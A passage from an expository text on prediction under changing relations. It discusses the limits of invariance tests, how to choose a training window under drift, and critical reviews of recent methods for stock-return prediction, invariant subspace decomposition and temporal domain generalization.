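Suppose that in one process, the relation between the features and the label never changes. A second process is identical through today, but the relation reverses tomorrow. The data available today have the same distribution in both, so any test is equally likely to reject invariance in either process, however long the record or powerful the test. A test that rejects invariance 5% of the time in the stable process therefore also rejects it 5% of the time on the day before the reversal, purely by chance.

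The Swiss franc is a real example. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank didn't let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. On 15 January 2015 it abandoned this floor without warning, and the franc rose sharply within minutes. Nobody could have worked out when the policy would end from the more than three years of data collected under it.

We can learn about the future from a stable past only if we assume some connection between them. For example, suppose that a relation has the same probability of breaking each year, independently of other years, and that we would notice every break. If we see no break in twenty years, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 14% a year. Even this modest conclusion applies to next year only if the probability stays the same as in the last twenty.

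## What can be guaranteed about predictions of the future?

The relation between features and label can also change gradually rather than abruptly. Old data are then misleading, and recent data are scarce. Any guarantee about the next period depends on how fast the relation changes and whether it keeps changing in the same way.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose the label is a coefficient times one feature, plus noise. The feature has variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and the coefficient rises by v every period. A regression on the last n periods estimates the average coefficient over that window, which is about n/2 periods out of date. Its expected squared error is roughly

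v²n²/4 + σ²/n

The first term is the cost of using old data, and the second is sampling error. Their sum is lowest at

n = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the best window is about 126 periods:

| Periods in the window | Error from drift | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 126 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 250 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
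| 500 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| 2,500 | 1.563 | 0.000 | 1.563 |

More history doesn't bring the error below 0.012, because anything older than 126 periods does more harm than good.

The best window also depends on the kind of drift. If the coefficient moves up or down by v at random, many of the moves cancel, and the error from drift is only about v²n/3. The best window is then √3·σ/v, or about 1,700 periods.

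If part of the relation doesn't drift, we can use all of history to estimate that part. With ten independent features whose coefficients all drift as in the table, the best total error is about 0.12. If seven of the coefficients are fixed and we know which, we can estimate those seven from 6,000 periods of history with a combined error of about 0.001, and the total falls to 0.037.

### A bound for stock returns

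Xu, Cheng and Lee (2025), in *A Causal Perspective of Stock Prediction Models*, derive an error bound for a target domain in the future. They divide past data into intervals of, for example, five trading days, and treat each interval as a source domain and the interval that follows them as the target. The label is a stock's return over the next day, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 in each domain, since an investor can profit just from knowing which stocks will do better than others.

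They start from a factor model, a standard tool in finance that splits a stock's return into

r = z₁f₁ + … + z_K f_K + noise

The exposures z describe the stock's characteristics, such as its size. The premiums f describe how the market rewards each characteristic during that interval. Xu and colleagues turn this into a structural causal model in which the exposures cause the return and the premiums are the causal coefficients. Because the premiums vary over time, the mechanism that generates the return also changes, so the exposures are not an invariant set.

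Because they consider exactly constant premiums unrealistic, Xu and colleagues look for combinations of exposures whose coefficients vary only a little. Let F_i be the coefficients of these combined features in interval i, and let ν be the vector with the smallest average distance to them. The definition of "generalizable" features has two tolerances, δ_f for the coefficients and δ_ε for the noise:

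- If the past coefficients are on average within δ_f of ν, then the future coefficients are also within δ_f of ν.
- If the average absolute noise in the past is at most δ_ε, then so is the average absolute noise in the future.

The limit on the noise rules out features whose coefficients are always zero, which would be perfectly stable but useless.

For a predictor g that multiplies learned features by fixed coefficients, the bound on the mean absolute error is

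future error ≤ average source error + average W_i + 2λ

Here W_i is the Wasserstein distance between interval i and the target, measured on the joint distribution of the prediction and the return. The last term contains the ideal joint error λ, with the source error averaged over the intervals. Unlike in the earlier bounds for matched representations, training can't increase λ, because λ is defined as a minimum over representations. λ depends only on which past intervals we use.

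If the features are generalizable and have the same distribution in every interval, the average W_i is at most

2δ_ε + 2√k·δ_f

where k is the number of learned features.

### Which terms can we know in advance?

We can compute only the source error in advance, because W_i and λ depend on future returns. We can measure how much the coefficients varied in the past, but the definition assumes that they will stay within the same range.

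The bound doesn't need λ. When the prediction and the return both change, the absolute error changes by at most the sum of the sizes of those changes. The future error is therefore at most the source error plus W_i, which is a stronger bound than the one with the extra 2λ.

With realistic noise, the bound is vacuous. Suppose returns are normally distributed, the market is perfectly stable, and the best features explain 1% of the variance. The best predictor then has a mean absolute error of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for always predicting zero. λ is 1.59, so the bound is at least 4.0. Removing λ and using the limit on W_i instead of its true value still gives a bound of 2.4.

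A more direct argument gives a better bound. The future return differs from the prediction by the noise plus the effect of the change in coefficients. The causal features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the mean absolute error is at most δ_ε + δ_f. With squared error, the risk in this example is at most 0.99 + δ_f², which is lower than the zero prediction's risk of 1 as long as δ_f is below 0.1. The guarantee is then useful, but it depends entirely on the assumption about future coefficients.

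Finding the right features requires another assumption. Xu and colleagues train a network to produce features that explain returns in each interval, and penalize differences between the intervals' coefficients. They prove that an idealized version of this method finds generalizable causal features if the coefficients of causal features vary less across the sources than those of spurious features. They leave open how to estimate either amount of variation.

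Their introductory example shows how this can go wrong. The label is a cause plus noise, an effect is the label plus more noise, and all three variances rise and fall together. With the equations as printed, the coefficient for predicting the label from the effect is always 2/3, although Xu and colleagues state that it varies over time. The effect therefore looks just as stable as the cause.

### Results on Chinese stocks, and the cost of a short window

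Xu and colleagues tested their method on the stocks of the 1,000 largest Chinese companies. They trained on 300 days, split into 60 five-day domains, used the next 50 days for validation, and then traded for about 120 days before retraining. Their method earned higher returns than ordinary training, both before and after adjusting for risk, in all nine combinations of three network types and three trading periods between September 2022 and March 2024. Combining the networks gave returns of 6.0% to 7.2% a year relative to holding equal amounts of all the stocks.

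The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from invariance, because the new method also rescales its features within each interval and can learn several uncorrelated features, while the ordinary networks have a single output. Xu and colleagues don't mention trading costs, which matter for a portfolio that changes every day.

To study the length of the window, they estimated λ for 32 target periods of 200 days each, using 200 to 1,300 days of earlier data as sources. Of the 20 thresholds they checked, λ exceeded 18 least often with the 200-day window and the other two least often with the 400-day window. The best window may be shorter still, because 200 days was the shortest they tried. Portfolio returns also tended to fall as the window grew, although the median risk-adjusted return was 20% higher with 400 days than with 200.

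These estimates of λ required training on data from the target period, so an investor could make them only for periods that have ended. They may help the investor choose a window for the next period if the market keeps changing at a similar rate.

A short window also makes unstable features harder to detect. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a crisis starts. A window of 350 trading days, about 1.4 years, then has an 86% chance of including no new crisis, compared with 35% for a ten-year window. A feature that works only in calm markets would therefore look invariant in most short windows. Splitting the window into 60 domains doesn't help, because they all come from the same calm period.

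Xu and colleagues suggest that domains need not be successive intervals, and that searching for better groupings could make spurious features easier to spot. As with ICP, though, the grouping must not depend on the label. For example, if the label is the feature plus normal noise of variance 1, and we group the days by whether the model's error was positive or negative, the average label given the feature differs by 1.6 between the groups, even though the relation between feature and label never changed.

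### Splitting a relation into fixed and changing parts

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, combine long and short windows. They assume a linear relation whose coefficients γ_t can change over time, and split it into

γ_t = β + δ_t

where β is fixed and δ_t changes. The two parts act on different combinations of the features.

In one example with two features, the first coefficient falls from 3.6 to 1.9 over the historical record, and the second rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Neither coefficient is stable, so a search over subsets of the features would find nothing useful. But if we rotate the axes by 30 degrees, the coefficient along one new axis stays at 2, while the coefficient along the other falls from 3 to 1.

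The method finds such axes in three steps:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the features in many time windows.
2. Look for a single rotation that splits the features into groups that are uncorrelated with one another in every window.
3. Estimate the coefficients in each window, and put the groups with constant coefficients into the fixed part.

The groups have to be uncorrelated because otherwise a regression that leaves out the changing part would attribute some of that part's effect to the fixed part. To use the split on new data, Lazzaretto and colleagues assume that the fixed and changing parts will remain uncorrelated and that β will stay the same. As with the invariance tests described earlier, past data can't confirm these assumptions.

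Under these assumptions, β has the best worst-case performance. Lazzaretto and colleagues measure a predictor by its explained variance, which is the variance of the label minus the variance of the prediction error. A predictor that puts any weight on the changing part can have an arbitrarily low explained variance, because the future coefficient may be large and have the opposite sign. β puts no weight on that part, and its explained variance is never negative.

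In the two-feature example, suppose both rotated features have variance 1 in the future. The fixed part explains a variance of 4. If we also use the changing part with its average past coefficient, 2, the total explained variance is 8 as long as the true coefficient stays at 2. The total drops to 4 if the coefficient falls to 1, and to −6 if it falls to −1.5, the lowest value in the simulated future. Keeping the changing part improves the predictions only if its coefficient stays above 1, half of the old estimate.

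### Adding a short window of recent data

Recent observations can then be used to estimate δ_t. Suppose there are n historical observations and m recent ones, the relation is constant from the start of the recent window to the time of the prediction, and we know the correct split. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that the expected squared error caused by wrong coefficients is at most

C₁·σ²·d_fixed/n + C₂·σ²·d_changing/m

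where the C's are constants and the d's are the numbers of dimensions in the two parts. A regression on the recent data alone has an error of at least about σ²(d_fixed + d_changing)/m.

With seven fixed and three changing dimensions, 6,000 historical observations, 30 recent ones, and a noise variance of 0.64, the errors are 0.065 with the split and 0.21 without it if the constants are close to 1. Nearly all of the 0.065 comes from the changing part, so more historical observations would hardly reduce it.

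The theorem doesn't cover errors in the split, which Lazzaretto and colleagues call the method's main limitation. In simulations with these dimensions, they moved the changing coefficients outside their historical range. With enough historical data, the estimated fixed part still explained some of the variance, while ordinary regression did worse than a constant prediction. With too little, the estimate of β can include some of the changing part. When recent data were also available, the method clearly outperformed a regression on those data alone with 15 or 20 recent observations, but this advantage had mostly disappeared with 100.

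They also used a light tunnel like the one in the experiments of Kostin and colleagues. The task was to predict an infrared reading from the brightness of a main lamp and two small LEDs. The lamp shines through two polarizing filters, and the angle between them changes over time and is hidden from the model. The LEDs' light doesn't pass through the filters. The table gives the share of variance explained, where a negative number is worse than a constant prediction:

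| Method | 7,000 historical observations | 1,000 later observations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part only | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.56 | −10.70 |
| Best worst case over the observed past | 0.48 | −2.19 |

The regression with the best worst-case performance on past data also fails, because the later filter angles were unlike the earlier ones. The fixed part avoids this failure but is of little use, since it explains only 6% of the variance. Adding a window of eight recent observations to the fixed part gave the best predictions, slightly better than a regression on those eight alone.

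Both LEDs affect the sensor in the same way at all times, so we might expect the fixed part to have two dimensions. The method found only one dimension, which consists mostly of the first LED. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest this is because the second LED happened to be correlated with the lamp in the historical data. A stable cause can therefore drop out of the fixed part if it is correlated with an unstable one.

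### Extrapolating the drift

A predictor can also try to continue the change. Take the coefficient that rises by 0.001 per period, and fit a straight line to its path over 2,500 periods. The table compares the squared error of this forecast 100 periods ahead with that of the average over the last 126 periods:

| What the coefficient does next | Straight line | Recent average |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 0.002 | 0.034 |
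| Stops | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Turns around | 0.042 | 0.009 |

Extrapolation is much better if the trend continues and much worse if it reverses. The 2,500 past periods are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to determine which row applies.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, extrapolate all the parameters of a neural network. Their method, FreKoo, treats the parameters in successive domains as a path through time and predicts the next point on it:

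1. A Fourier transform splits the path into waves of different frequencies. The strongest waves form the main part, which is meant to capture trends and cycles.
2. An encoder translates the main part into new coordinates, in which a single learned matrix K moves it forward by one period.
3. A penalty smooths the rest of the path, and the forecast carries its latest value forward unchanged.
4. A decoder turns the sum of the two parts back into network parameters.

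Yu and colleagues bound the excess risk in the next domain by

L·(E_main + E_rest) + a term of order 1/√n

E_main and E_rest are the errors in the two forecasts, L measures how sensitive the loss is to these errors, and n is the number of target examples. We can't calculate the forecast errors until the next domain arrives. The last term is odd because it shrinks as the target sample grows, although training uses no target data.

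A further result limits how quickly an error in the main part can grow when K is applied repeatedly. If all the eigenvalues of K are smaller than 1 in size, the error shrinks over time, but so does the predicted pattern. A cycle that continues forever needs eigenvalues of size exactly 1, and errors then don't die out. A steady trend needs a form of K that allows errors to grow in proportion to the number of periods. The result assumes that K still describes the drift. If the drift changes direction, as in the last row of the table, the bound remains true only because E_main becomes large.

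### How well extrapolation works on benchmarks

Yu and colleagues compared FreKoo with other methods on seven datasets. DRAIN is an earlier method that also forecasts network parameters. The numbers are percentages of wrong answers, except in the last two rows, which give mean absolute errors:

| Dataset | Ordinary training on all past domains | Latest domain only | DRAIN | FreKoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
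| Rotating crescents | 22.4 | 14.9 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Rotating digits | 18.6 | 17.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| News popularity | 33.8 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 32.3 |
| Shuttle | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Electricity | 23.0 | 25.8 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| House prices | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Appliance energy | 10.2 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Training on only the latest domain worked better than training on all of them on four datasets and worse on three, so neither is a safe default. Extrapolation helped most on the crescents, which rotate by the same 18 degrees from each domain to the next. On news popularity, FreKoo improved on ordinary training by only 1.5 percentage points, and seven of the eight other methods designed for changing domains did worse than ordinary training.

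The forecasting step accounts for much of the gain. Without the matrix K, FreKoo's error on the electricity data rose from 9.2% to 28.9%, which is higher than the error with ordinary training. Yu and colleagues built a longer test in which the crescents rotate back and forth over 37 domains. After training on the first 36, FreKoo predicted the last one better than three other methods, including DRAIN.

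The comparison doesn't include IRM or ICP, so it can't show whether extrapolation works better than searching for invariant features. Each test also has a single target, the domain that comes right after the training data. Yu and colleagues repeated every test five times, but the repetitions only show how much the results vary between training runs, not how often a trend that held throughout the training data would continue into the next domain.
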